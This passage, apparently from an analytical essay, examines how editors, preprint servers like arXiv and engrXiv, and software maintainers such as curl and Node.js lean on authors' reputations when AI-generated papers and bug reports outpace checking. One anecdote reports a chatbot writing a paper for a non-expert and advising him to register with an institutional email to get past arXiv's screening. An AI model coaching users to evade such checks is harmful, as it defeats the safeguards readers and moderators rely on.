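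Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it looks if they copy each other. Suppose expert X accepts a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. A novice who started at even odds should be 80% confident after hearing that X accepts the claim. If Y is equally reliable and judges independently, Y's agreement raises this to 94%. But if Y goes along with X nine times out of ten whether or not the claim is true, Y's agreement adds nothing. Goldman shows that Y's agreement counts as evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. Likewise, if fifty editors trust an author because one early referee did, the author's reputation rests on one check.

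A source's interests are often easier for outsiders to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) objects that novices cannot use Goldman's evidence well unless they already know whom to trust. They would need knowledge of the field to judge whether experts agree too readily or whether a funding source distorts their work. Smooth arguments may come from well-prepared lobbyists, and both sides of a long dispute can usually produce people with excellent credentials. On Levy's account, people trust or distrust a university's professors according to how they already regard the university, so they have no independent grounds for deciding who is reliable.

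This is a serious objection for public disputes such as those over climate change, which Levy mainly has in mind. It is weaker where results become clear fairly soon. A developer can test whether a bug reproduces, and a court can find out whether a cited case exists. Levy accepts that track records work in easy cases and argues that this is why disputes about those cases rarely last. Much published research is harder to judge, because nobody repeats the work and no later event shows whether it was right. Its readers often do what Levy describes and extend their trust in a journal or university to a person.

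Levy would rather improve the signals than teach novices to interpret them. As trade grew and buyers could no longer rely on knowing the seller, governments and trade associations developed other ways to vouch for quality. He thinks expert knowledge needs something similar.

### Ordering the queue and replacing the check

A recipient can use reputation to decide what to check first or what not to check at all. If a maintainer reads reports from known contributors first but accepts nothing unread, an undeserved reputation wastes time and delays better reports. If the maintainer accepts a known contributor's code unread, an undeserved reputation can let faulty code into the program. Skipping the check also means the maintainer learns nothing new about whether the contributor deserves the reputation.

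The best order for checking authors depends on what happens to the work left unchecked. Suppose the recipient will use some of it anyway. Under Kuhle's payoffs, checking then gains (1 − *ρ*)*D* for an author the recipient would otherwise trust, and *ρV* for one the recipient would otherwise ignore. If *V* is 1 and *D* is 2, checking gains 0.10 for an author with *ρ* = 0.95, 0.30 for one with *ρ* = 0.30, and about 0.67 for one with *ρ* = 0.67. The recipient should start with authors whose *ρ* is near *D*/(*V* + *D*), where trusting and ignoring are about equally good, and leave the most famous authors until late.

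Many journals and software projects have a policy, at least on paper, that nothing goes forward without a check. Under that policy, the gain from each check is *ρV*, whoever the author is, so it makes sense to start with the most reputable. A recipient who checks famous authors first but then accepts some work unchecked is using the wrong order, because the first checks go where they prevent the least damage.

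A ban on unchecked work can exclude work that is probably correct. Suppose a recipient has time to check one of three submissions, whose authors have a 0.95, 0.67 and 0.30 probability of being right. Using correct work gains 1 unit, and using wrong work loses 2. Trusting the first author, checking the second and ignoring the third gains about 1.52 units on average. Under a ban, the best option is to check the first, which gains 0.95 on average. But if using wrong work loses 50 units, trusting the first author loses 1.55 on average, and the ban is clearly better. Relying on reputation instead of checking is therefore easier to defend for a paper that someone will skim for ideas than for code that runs on millions of machines.

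A rule that only sets the order in which submissions are checked can still exclude some of them. If a recipient gets 2,530 submissions and can check only 730, working down from the top leaves the last 1,800 unchecked, much as if the recipient had ignored their authors from the start.

### A person's record and an institution's name

When a recipient knows the institution but not the person, the natural estimate of the person's reliability is the institution's average. Economists call it *statistical discrimination* when people treat an individual according to the average of a group, without necessarily being prejudiced against the group. The literature goes back to Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow in the early 1970s.

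Suppose a law firm has ten lawyers. Eight write briefs that are sound 95% of the time, and two write briefs that are sound 20% of the time, so the firm's average is 80%. If checking a brief reduces the judge's payoff by 0.5, a judge who knows only the average will trust all ten lawyers, since 0.80 is above the cutoff of 0.75. With one brief from each lawyer, the expected total payoff is 4.0. A judge who knew the individual records would trust the eight, ignore the two, and expect 6.8. Relying on the firm's name is still better than ignoring everybody, but the two careless lawyers benefit from their colleagues' work, and a careful lawyer at a firm with a poor average would get no credit for being careful.

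An institution's name should count for less as a person's own record grows. One simple way to do this is to treat the institutional average as a few checked submissions. If the firm's 80% average counts as four checked briefs, 3.2 of them sound, a new lawyer starts at 80%. If six of that lawyer's briefs are then checked and three are sound, the estimate falls to (3 + 3.2)/(6 + 4), or 62%, and the judge should no longer trust the lawyer unchecked. This works only if someone keeps the personal record and readers look it up.

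Goldman gives the best argument for giving weight to institutions. If proven experts train others, it is reasonable to expect the trainees to have some of that expertise too. He adds that this depends on how well the institution trains people and how strictly it awards its credentials. A degree shows that someone could once do the work, but it is weaker evidence that they did a particular piece of work themselves or checked what an AI system produced.

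Groups of equal ability can also end up with unequal reputations. *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets*, a preliminary paper by Che, Kim and Zhong (2019), models a market in which sellers have a good or a bad rating and each sale may correct a wrong one. Suppose sellers switch between high and low quality about once a year, and a sale has an even chance of correcting a wrong rating. If well-rated sellers in one group make eight sales a year, each has an 83% chance of being high quality. If well-rated sellers in the other group make two, the chance is 67%. Buyers therefore have reason to prefer the first group, which brings it more sales and keeps its ratings more accurate. Che and colleagues show that under some conditions this can continue indefinitely, even though the groups are identical and the rating system treats them alike.

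The same thing could happen to universities if referees examined work from some of them more often. But in Che and colleagues' market every sale can reveal quality, whereas readers can use a paper for years without learning that it is wrong. If readers stop checking a famous university's work because they trust it, the university's reputation becomes less informative and its advantage no longer rests on better evidence.

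### How newcomers stay unknown

Readers in Kuhle's model consider one paper at a time, so they ignore some newcomers who are worth checking. Suppose half of all newcomers are right 90% of the time and the other half 10%, and checking a paper lowers a reader's payoff by 0.55. A newcomer's first paper has a 50% chance of being right, which is below the cutoff of 55%, and checking it loses 0.05 on average. But if the check shows that the paper is correct, the newcomer's next paper has an 82% chance of being correct. Readers can then trust the author and expect 0.46 from that paper. Half of first papers are correct, so the first check brings an expected 0.23 from the second paper alone, more than the 0.05 it loses.

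Checking an unknown author's work often benefits people other than the checker. A referee who spends an afternoon on it makes it easier for later editors and readers to judge that author, but gets none of that time back. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020) studies a similar problem in hiring, where a series of firms learn from each other's past hires but each considers only its own interests when it hires. The firms can underestimate a group permanently because they hire too few of its members to discover the mistake. When the groups are equal, the losses grow in proportion to the number of hiring decisions, so the outcome is wasteful as well as unfair.

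One remedy is to distinguish authors who have no record from those who have a bad one. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) proposes a system that displays how uncertain each author's score is and uses that uncertainty to choose which authors to explore. An editor could similarly reserve one check in ten for authors without a record. That leaves fewer checks for better-known authors, and it works only if the results reach other editors.

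*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) offers a harsher argument for distrusting newcomers. It considers online communities in which anyone can drop a bad reputation by registering under a new name. In its model, players meet at random and can cooperate or cheat. If veterans treated every newcomer well, a player could cheat, change names and start again. Veterans prevent this by treating newcomers badly for a while, so that starting again carries a penalty.

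Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large community with a small, steady rate of mistakes or malice, no stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation than one in which newcomers must accept poor treatment until they have earned trust. A community could in principle welcome newcomers and threaten to end all cooperation forever if anyone cheated, but a single mistake would then destroy it. Honest newcomers are distrusted because others can pretend to be new. Because the model leaves out differences in skill, this distrust needn't mean that newcomers are worse at anything. The model fits bug reports from throwaway accounts better than papers from doctoral students, who can't easily change their names and start again.

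Friedman and Resnick discuss entry fees, which let a community trust newcomers but keep some people out. They also propose giving each person one permanent, anonymous identifier per community, so that people could not escape a bad record by changing names.

Newcomers can also make their work easier to check. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked people who review AI-written code contributions what makes a newcomer's contribution credible. They gave most weight to behaviour during the review, such as keeping the change small, providing evidence of testing, and responding to automated checks and reviewers' comments. In Kuhle's terms, a small change with good tests takes less effort to check, so an author with a low reputation can clear the cutoff without first building a better reputation. But AI can also write a convincing explanation or a plausible list of tests, so reviewers still have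 to run the tests.

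## Peer review and preprint servers

Referees paid attention to authors' names long before AI could write papers. In *Nobel and Novice* (2022), Jürgen Huber and colleagues invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known research associate. Of the referees who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the associate's.

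All the reviewers read the same manuscript, so its quality can't explain the gap. Researchers were also more willing to review the paper when they saw the laureate's name. When editors have to send several invitations to get one review, a famous author's paper may therefore be reviewed sooner as well as more favorably.

Editors ask for a review to learn more than what they can already infer from the author's name. A referee who simply defers to the name adds no information, like Goldman's experts who copy each other, even though a laureate's papers are probably right more often than a newcomer's. The editor usually can't tell such a report from one that judges only the content.

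Huber and colleagues used a single paper with an extreme contrast between its authors. Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin tested more ordinary differences between authors in a study of WSDM, a selective computing conference, published in 2017. Each paper had two reviewers who could see the authors' names and affiliations and two who couldn't. Seeing this information multiplied the odds that a reviewer would recommend acceptance by 1.63 for papers by famous authors, 1.58 for papers from top universities and 2.10 for papers from top companies. If a reviewer who couldn't see it had a 30% chance of recommending a paper, the chance for one who could would be about 41%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

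Other studies found smaller effects. Mengyi Sun and colleagues examined 5,027 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR, which began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2018. The most prestigious authors got lower scores after the change, but about as many of their papers were accepted, because many had been well above the acceptance threshold. In an experiment that Rebecca Blank published in 1991, the *American Economic Review* hid the authors' names on a random half of its submissions. Hiding names made little difference to authors at top universities or low-ranked ones, but authors at universities just below the top did worse. Names probably matter most when a paper is near the acceptance threshold or hard to judge, and AI has made more papers hard to judge.

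### Blinding and preprints

In *single-blind* review, referees know who wrote the paper but authors don't know who the referees are. In *double-blind* review, neither knows who the other is. Double-blind review stops referees from using an author's reputation, but the editor can usually still see the names when deciding whether to reject a paper without review.

Blind review is harder to maintain when checking takes a lot of effort. In Kuhle's example, where reputations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a reader who can't see names must treat every paper as 50% likely to be correct. Once the cost of a check exceeds 0.5, that reader does best to ignore every paper. A reader who can see names still finds some authors worth checking until the cost reaches 2/3. A journal that has promised every author a review can't simply stop checking, but it has more reason to look at names as reviewers become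 scarcer.

Preprints undo much of the blinding, because a referee can identify the authors by searching for the title if the paper has already been posted under their names. Charvi Rastogi and colleagues surveyed reviewers at two double-blind computer science conferences in 2021, and more than a third admitted searching online for a paper they were reviewing. Before preprint servers existed, blinded referees had to guess who wrote a paper, though a little under half of those in Blank's experiment guessed correctly.

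Readers of preprints see the authors' names but no referee's verdict, so they may rely on names more than journal readers do. Miura and Sakata (2025), in *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite*, found some evidence of this in citations. They matched each category of arXiv and bioRxiv with ten journals of similar subject, age and average citation count. They compared how unequally papers were cited over five years using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every paper gets the same number of citations and close to 1 if a single paper gets them all. In every category, citations were spread more unequally among preprints than among papers in the matched journals.

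Papers that already have many citations tend to attract more, but this tendency was no stronger among preprints than in journals. The authors' standing did seem to matter more for preprints. Miura and Sakata divided authors who had published in both places into a top group and an average group by their journal citations, and the citation gap between the groups was wider for their preprints. They suggest that researchers are more cautious about citing an unknown author when no journal has approved the paper.

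That is plausible, but journals also reject weak papers, so the papers they publish vary less in quality. This could make citations more equal even if readers ignored names. The preprint categories are also much larger than the journals, with 116,555 computer science preprints compared with an average of 1,348 papers per matched journal, so a larger share of preprints may get no attention. If readers do favour known names, the habit predates ChatGPT, because most of these preprints were more than five years old at the time of the analysis.

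### arXiv's rules since 2025

arXiv has always relied partly on who the author is. Its founder, Paul Ginsparg, told Singh (2025), who studies how AI is changing scientific work, that its moderators do "career review" rather than peer review. A moderator who knew the field and the people in it could skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day and usually see at a glance whether an author was familiar with earlier work. Fluent AI-written text defeats the glance, since the gaps appear only when someone tries to follow the argument.

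The preprint server arXiv also treated a university email address as a sign that a new submitter was a real researcher. Ginsparg's son once asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes, it wrote a professional-looking paper with figures and references and explained how to submit it to arXiv. When he asked whether his lack of expertise would be a problem, it advised him to register with an institutional email address. Many people who do no research in the field have one, including alumni and hospital staff.

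In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped taking survey articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review (*Attention Authors*, 2025). Many of the surveys it had been receiving were "little more than annotated bibliographies", according to the statement that 404 Media quoted.

For *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025) collected 10,063 computer science surveys posted between 2020 and 2024. The yearly number of surveys rose faster from about 2022, as did the number of people who posted more than three in a month with fewer than two collaborators. Some of the suspicious surveys came from authors with little or no earlier work in the field they were reviewing, which was a stronger warning sign than the writing itself.

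arXiv could have judged surveys by those records. It chose instead to require a *stamp*, meaning a public mark of approval that readers take as evidence of checking. A well-known professor needs one as much as a newcomer does, which is fairer. But the work of checking has moved to journals and conferences, which are short of reviewers too, and a survey of a fast-moving subject may be out of date by the time one of them accepts it.

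Since 21 January 2026, first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field, because an institutional email address is no longer enough (Library Learning Space, 2026). People who have already posted in that section are exempt. Ralph Wijers, the chair of arXiv's editorial council, said the rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish. It was reasonable to start with new submitters, since Ginsparg had said that the surge came mainly from them, but Kusumegi and colleagues' estimates suggest that existing authors who took up AI were also posting more.

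The January rule gives less weight to institutional reputation and more to personal vouching. A university's reputation extends to everyone with an address there, whereas an endorser is supposed to know the author or at least see the paper. According to *Math Endorsement*, arXiv's page for mathematicians, an institutional address still helps, because an author who has one and claims a paper that a co-author submitted may get an automatic endorsement.

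An arXiv endorsement is weak evidence about any particular paper. arXiv tells endorsers that they are not doing peer review and don't need to verify that the work is correct. It keeps their names private, so a careless endorsement doesn't hurt an endorser's reputation with readers, although arXiv can suspend the right to endorse. An endorsement also covers a whole subject area, so an author who has one can submit many papers.

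Submissions kept rising after January and passed 30,000 a month for the first time in March, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). The rule may still have worked, because submissions might have risen even more without it. The number of first-time submitters before and after the change would be better evidence.

In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check an AI system's output. 404 Media reported examples from Thomas Dietterich, who chaired arXiv's computer science section, such as invented references and a leftover note telling the author to fill in the real experimental numbers. He argued that such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper". This makes sense as a way to save time, because a moderator can look up a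 reference in a minute or two, and an author who didn't do even that probably didn't check the harder parts.

According to heise online, a moderator must document the violation and arXiv must confirm it before imposing a ban, and authors can appeal. Dietterich said that after the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's papers before arXiv will take them. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, later told CERN Courier (2026) that this requirement applies in "a number of cases" and typically ends after three such papers.

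The January rule should make the ban harder to escape, because a banned author who registers on arXiv under another name now has to find an endorser. In Friedman and Resnick's model, people can easily drop a bad reputation when a new name takes no money or effort to get.

arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, but it makes an exception for scientific collaborations with thousands of members. If one member posts a bad paper without clearance, arXiv leaves it to the collaboration to identify and punish that person, though it may suspend them as well. This is sensible, since nobody wants to ban 3,000 physicists for one person's carelessness, and large collaborations have their own internal review. But it is also a case of institutional reputation earning lighter treatment. Sigurðsson added that people with no connection to a collaboration have put its name on a paper without telling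 it.

arXiv's ban may be hard to enforce. Times Higher Education cites a study in which Zhenyue Zhao and colleagues, including Ginsparg, found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted on four preprint servers in 2025. Invented references have also turned up in accepted conference papers. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, pointed out that the study implies thousands of offending arXiv manuscripts a year, and that staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If arXiv punishes only a few offenders, the ban won't deter many people. Moderators would also have to choose whom to pursue, and an author's standing could influence that choice.

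In October 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. The server had received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier, and they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. In a statement reported by Gault (2026), Dietterich said that a fairly small share of authors were submitting many poor papers and taking up much of the moderators' time. The Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 (2026), summarising a report in *Nature*, reported nearly 300 volunteer moderators and a backlog of almost 4,000 papers, or about four days' work.

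The January rule exempts people who have already posted in a section, but the cap allows everyone the same two submissions, whatever their reputation. It counts a paper only against the person who submits it. telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blogger, expected large collaborations to get around the cap by taking turns, and a paper mill could do the same. arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September. One month is too short to judge the cap, but it hasn't brought the total down yet.

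Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap penalises researchers who have done nothing wrong, such as a lab with three papers ready after two years of work. Rejected papers count towards the limit, so a mistaken rejection uses up half of an author's monthly allowance. Avasthi thinks that if a small share of authors is causing the trouble, arXiv should act against them. That is a fair criticism, but arXiv would then have to identify those authors, either by checking more papers or by looking at authors' records. A uniform cap avoids this but slows down some good researchers.

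### Authors without an institution

Independent researchers had trouble getting endorsements even before the rule changed in January 2026, because they often had no institutional address. In the *Open Letter* (2026), one of them published an exchange with arXiv's support staff from 11 to 16 January, just before the change. The researcher asked for a provisional route in which arXiv would review a first submission itself. After the researcher disclosed a disability and requested an accommodation, arXiv replied that it could not make exceptions and kept no list of potential endorsers beyond what was on its site. The researcher argues that this treatment conflicts with US disability law.

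One complaint isn't enough to tell how many good papers the system keeps out, but it does illustrate the difficulty for authors who know nobody in the field. They have to ask strangers to vouch for them, and some established researchers turn down all such requests because they have no time to sort through them. The January rule imposed the same requirement on newcomers with university addresses, though a doctoral student can usually ask a supervisor. Working at a university therefore still makes it much easier to find someone to vouch for a paper, even if the university's name may no longer be enough to get an author onto arXiv.

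engrXiv, the engineering server, has responded differently. Its submissions rose from about 60 a month to nearly 200, and many came from self-described independent researchers who, as engrXiv put it, "may or may not be real people". It now examines papers that look AI-generated more closely and may ask independent researchers for further proof of identity. It expects this to delay some legitimate work. It was reluctant to go further and restrict unaffiliated authors, because it doesn't believe that good engineering research comes only from academic facilities.

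Proving who you are is much easier than finding an employer or an endorser. Identity checks are also useful, because a server can't track someone's submissions without knowing who sent them. But engrXiv singles out unaffiliated authors for these checks, so people with an institution still get an easier start. Someone with a bad paper could also pass an identity check, so volunteers would still have to examine the paper. They already had many to examine in 2025, when the number of preprints that engrXiv posted rose from about 640 to nearly 1,200 despite stricter moderation.

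### What happened at one journal

Journals rarely publish what happens to the papers they reject, but *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports this for *Organization Science*, a leading management journal. The study covers all 6,957 first submissions from January 2021 to February 2026 and estimates how much of each abstract was written by AI, using a detector called Pangram. The journal received 42% more submissions in the two years to November 2025 than in the roughly two years to November 2023, and heavier use of AI accounts for nearly all of the growth.

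After ChatGPT's release, papers with a lot of AI writing did much worse:

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

The last figure, 3.2%, is probably a little too low. Of the 144 papers in the bottom row that went to referees, 83 were rejected and 15 received an invitation to revise. The other 46 had neither outcome, presumably because they were recent. If they do as well as the 98 with outcomes, the figure will rise to nearly 5%, still less than half the rate for papers with little AI writing.

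Gartenberg and colleagues think the editors mostly didn't recognise the text as AI-generated and rejected these papers because they were weak. This suggests that editors could still judge content without relying on names. But among papers by the same authors, the AI score no longer predicted the decision. Much of the pattern in the table may therefore come from differences between authors who rely heavily on AI and those who don't. The editors could have detected those differences in the manuscripts, the names, or both.

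Affiliation was strongly related to the first decision. Teams based entirely outside the main English-speaking countries were 32 percentage points more likely to be rejected without review than other teams with similar AI scores and readability. By comparison, entirely AI-written papers were only 19 points more likely to be rejected at this stage than papers with no AI writing. Among papers that reached referees, the gap between the two groups of teams was about 8 points. AI writing didn't narrow the gap at the first stage, although teams outside the English-speaking countries presumably had the most to gain from help with English.

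The figures can't establish that editors judged papers by where the authors worked, even though editors can usually see affiliations and referees often can't. The papers may have differed in topic, theory or methods, and those that survived the first decision were probably more alike, which would shrink the gap at the next stage. The comparison also covers the whole period from 2021, so it can't show whether affiliation counted for more after AI arrived.

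### Ranking preprints by their authors

Some readers now openly use reputation to decide what to read. Chen and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Ant Group built KnowMe Paper Radar, which ranks new arXiv papers. It multiplies a paper's relevance to the reader's interests by the credit score of its strongest recognised author, then adjusts the result for the paper's age and other factors. The credit score is based mainly on published rankings of AI researchers and lists of productive professors at leading departments. Technical reports under a large institution's name get a bonus.

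The tool gives no credit for a famous name alone, because two people can share a name and anyone can type one into a list of authors. It first looks for confirmation, such as a matching affiliation or a co-author who also appears on one of that person's confirmed papers. Newcomers can get some credit by working with established researchers, and they keep part of it when they later publish with other people. The tool limits how much this shared credit can add to a paper's score. Shared credit helps students in well-known groups most and does little for an author who works alone.

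Chen and colleagues tested the approach on 10,386 papers from September and October 2026. Papers with a recognised author were twice as likely as the rest to reach the top tenth by early citations. However, the tool has to improve on a ranking by relevance alone. Adding author credit to that ranking raised the share of highly cited papers in its top tenth each month by 3.8 percentage points from May to August, but by only 1.1 points in September and October.

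Early citations also measure attention, which a paper can get without being right. If researchers cite preprints partly because of who wrote them, as Miura and Sakata's results suggest, a tool that favours known authors will predict citations well even when those authors' papers are no better than others. If enough people use the tool and cite what it ranks first, its predictions will become more accurate even if the papers don't improve. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that famous names can attract too much attention, and show readers how much each factor contributed to a score. But a reader who has time for 200 of the month's 20,000 computer science papers will rarely get far enough down the list to see many papers by unknown authors.

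### Whether referees now rely more on names

arXiv's endorsement rule, engrXiv's extra checks and KnowMe's rankings all use an author's standing openly, and the first two are explicit responses to AI-generated work. It is much less certain that individual referees now give more weight to names because of AI. Kusumegi and colleagues predicted that they would but didn't test it, and the experiments by Huber, Tomkins and their colleagues took place before ChatGPT.

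There are good reasons to expect referees to rely more on institutional reputation. Employers on Freelancer.com appear to have relied more on reputation once cover letters stopped being informative, and referees have less time per paper than they used to. But employers on that site can see a reputation score beside every bid, while many referees are not supposed to know who wrote the paper. Referees also have to write a report on the paper's content, which makes it harder to decide on the name alone. And if they are like the email readers in Zhu and Molnar's experiment, some still take fluent prose at face value and have no reason to look for a substitute.

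A conference could test this by repeating the 2017 experiment, giving each paper two reviewers who can see the names and two who can't. If AI has made referees rely more on reputation, the odds multiplier for famous authors should now be well above 1.63. Comparing papers that have little AI writing with papers that have a lot would make the test better, because conferences and their reviewers have changed in other ways since 2017. If names now mattered more in both groups, referees might just be short of time. An increase only in the group with a lot of AI writing would be much stronger evidence that referees had stopped trusting the text and were relying on the author instead.

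## Bug reports and code contributions

Screening by reputation can be observed more directly in security reporting than in peer review, because software maintainers nearly always know which account sent a bug report, while referees are often not supposed to know who wrote a paper. HackerOne, a platform where many projects receive reports of security flaws, calculates a score from each account's record and lets projects turn away accounts that score too low.

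### What a false report costs

curl runs in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles, so its maintainers feel they can't ignore a claim that it has a security hole. As Daniel Stenberg (2025), curl's founder, explains in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, each report went privately to a team of seven experienced maintainers. They tried to reproduce the problem, questioned the reporter and decided whether it was a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or nothing at all, which could take anything from hours to several days. For a real vulnerability, they then agreed on a severity level, wrote a patch, worked out which versions were affected, and published an advisory with a CVE number, the public identifier for a known flaw.

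In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that a report took three or four people half an hour each, and sometimes up to three hours. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of expert time per report, and curl had just received eight in a week. Some of the team had only about three hours a week for curl. By early July 2025, about 5% of that year's reports had proved to be genuine vulnerabilities. At that rate, the team would spend roughly 30 to 230 hours on 19 other reports for each genuine one, probably nearer the low end because three hours was the exception.

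Some false reports were elaborate. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes one from May 2025 about HTTP/3, a web protocol. It included a demonstration of the attack and output from a debugger, but the debugger session was fake and the function the report blamed did not exist in curl. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on it.

### How HackerOne's Signal score works

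HackerOne adds or subtracts points for a researcher when a project closes a report. In its long-standing scheme, a valid report adds 7 points, an "informative" one adds none, a "not applicable" one subtracts 5, and spam subtracts 10. *Signal* is the average points per report, so nobody can score above 7. According to its *Signal Requirements* page, HackerOne counts only the last 365 days when deciding who may submit.

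Each project can set a minimum Signal from −1.0 to 7.0, or none. The long-standing default is 0.0, which keeps out people whose recent record is negative overall. HackerOne recommends 1.0 to new programs that want fewer reports, and warns that only a minority of active researchers score above 3.0.

These thresholds allow many invalid reports. If a researcher's reports are all either valid or not applicable, their Signal is 1.0 when half are valid and 0.0 when about 42% are. A researcher with 20 valid reports in the past year could send 20 worthless ones and still have a Signal of 1.0.

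Researchers below a project's threshold get three trial reports to use across all the projects whose requirements they don't meet. If any project accepts one of their reports, the allowance goes back to three. A duplicate of a valid report restores one trial report if the original was still private. Researchers who use all three without success must wait 90 days for more.

Suppose each report from a careless newcomer has a 5% chance of being valid, and each report from a careful newcomer has a 50% chance. The chance of getting at least one of three reports accepted is then 14% for the careless newcomer and 88% for the careful one. Checking three reports is therefore enough to tell most careless newcomers from careful ones, and other projects can use the result. But the three-report allowance applies to each account, so anyone can get three more by opening a new account.

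### Node.js turns newcomers away

The security team of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser, received more than 30 reports between 15 December 2025 and 15 January 2026. In *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026), the team said this was more than it could handle and announced that reporters would need a HackerOne Signal of at least 1.0. Newcomers could still send a limited number of reports.

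That exception lasted about a month. On 19 February, Node.js closed its HackerOne form to new researchers with no Signal and told them to contact its security staff on Slack. People whose Signal was too low could also use Slack.

This rule is hard to evade with a new account, because the new account has no Signal either. Newcomers can still report flaws over Slack, though they must first get somebody to answer a message. More seriously, they presumably earn no Signal for these reports, so they have to build a record with other projects, which must then check their early work. If every project followed Node.js, no newcomer could get a Signal.

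### Why reputation did not save curl's bounty

In a 2025 post, Stenberg wrote that reputation "doesn't help". When curl closed a report as not applicable, HackerOne lowered the sender's reputation, but only experienced researchers had much reason to care. A newcomer could open another account the following week. Banning people failed for the same reason. Friedman and Resnick described this problem of cheap pseudonyms, but curl also seemed to face a thousand new senders for every one who left.

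Stenberg also tried asking reporters whether they had used AI. According to Brockmeier, curl added the question to its form, and reporters answered honestly in three or four cases and then stopped admitting it. Public ridicule worked somewhat better, but not well enough.

curl had paid rewards for valid reports since 2019. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg counts 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in payments. In earlier years, over 15% of reports had led to a confirmed vulnerability, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. He suspected that money was attracting people who had nothing to lose by guessing, and curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026.

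At the same time, curl moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, where it already kept its code. GitHub offered no way to publish rejected reports, label them for statistics or hold a private discussion within the team, so curl went back to HackerOne on 1 March. Although HackerOne's reputation system had failed him, Stenberg still thought that maintainers would eventually need to know how a reporter had behaved towards other projects, which is hard to track by email.

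From March, the reports were much better. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) puts the confirmed share at 15–16%, with about twice as many reports as in 2025. Almost all of the reports involved AI. The end of the bounty can't explain why good reports became so much more common, though it may have driven away some of the worst senders. When Stenberg asked on social media, people from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel, said they had seen the same trend, and it is very unlikely that all of those projects had ended a bounty that winter.

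Better tools are the likelier explanation. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found less than 20% of the flaws in a benchmark called CyberGym at the start of 2025 and more than 85% in 2026. Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that made-up reports had practically disappeared by October.

The case mostly shows that punishing bad senders doesn't work when they can change accounts. It is weaker evidence about rules like Node.js's, which require a good record, although people can also build a good record to exploit it. At curl, the quality of reports changed within a couple of months, but Signal covers a year, so a strict threshold of this kind in March would have excluded many people because of reports they had written with worse tools.

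### Good reports took more time than bad ones

curl received twice as many reports, and three times the share were confirmed, so it had about six times as many real vulnerabilities to deal with. The team can close a false report once it finds the mistake, but a real one also needs a patch and an advisory. In May 2026, Stenberg was spending almost all his days on security reports, and his wife had expressed concern about his working hours for the first time.

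The maintainers then stopped accepting security reports from 1 July to 3 August. In his announcement, *curl summer of bliss* (2026), Stenberg exempted customers with paid support contracts and told anyone worried about an emergency that they could buy one. Everyone else had to wait, including famous researchers.

The maintainers rested, reviewed pending code and worked on neglected features. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg reports that no emergency arose and no new customers signed up. He couldn't yet rule out that attackers had taken advantage of the month, though it would have surprised him. The lack of visible damage is reassuring, but curl's recent vulnerabilities had almost all been minor, and a project with more serious flaws would have taken a greater risk.

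The pause only postponed the work. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 16 October 2026 that 24 vulnerabilities were published with a single release. The following week, about ten new reports arrived each day for several days.

curl then changed how it handles reports again. Since 26 October, people have had to post reports of low or medium severity on curl's public issue tracker, and only those of high or critical severity stay private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says the change does not reduce the work of handling a report but may spread it among more people. Maintainers label each report as awaiting assessment, and anyone can comment on it or propose a fix. In *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026), Stenberg also invites people to dispute the team's decisions.

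This way, curl sorts reports by how much damage the flaw could do (Kuhle's *D*) instead of by the sender's reputation (*ρ*). That makes sense when most senders have good tools and differ less than they used to. Reporters could in theory mistake a serious flaw for a minor one and publish it, but Stenberg says researchers practically never understate their findings. The more definite drawback is that attackers can read about minor flaws before users receive the fix.

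Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, recommends that other projects do something similar. It is too early to say whether curl's approach saves its team time. By mid-November, Stenberg had counted more than 50 public reports. Eight more arrived in the week before his 21 November email. None was a vulnerability, but the team could turn them into ordinary bugs with very little effort because they were already on the public tracker.

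### Reports from AI companies

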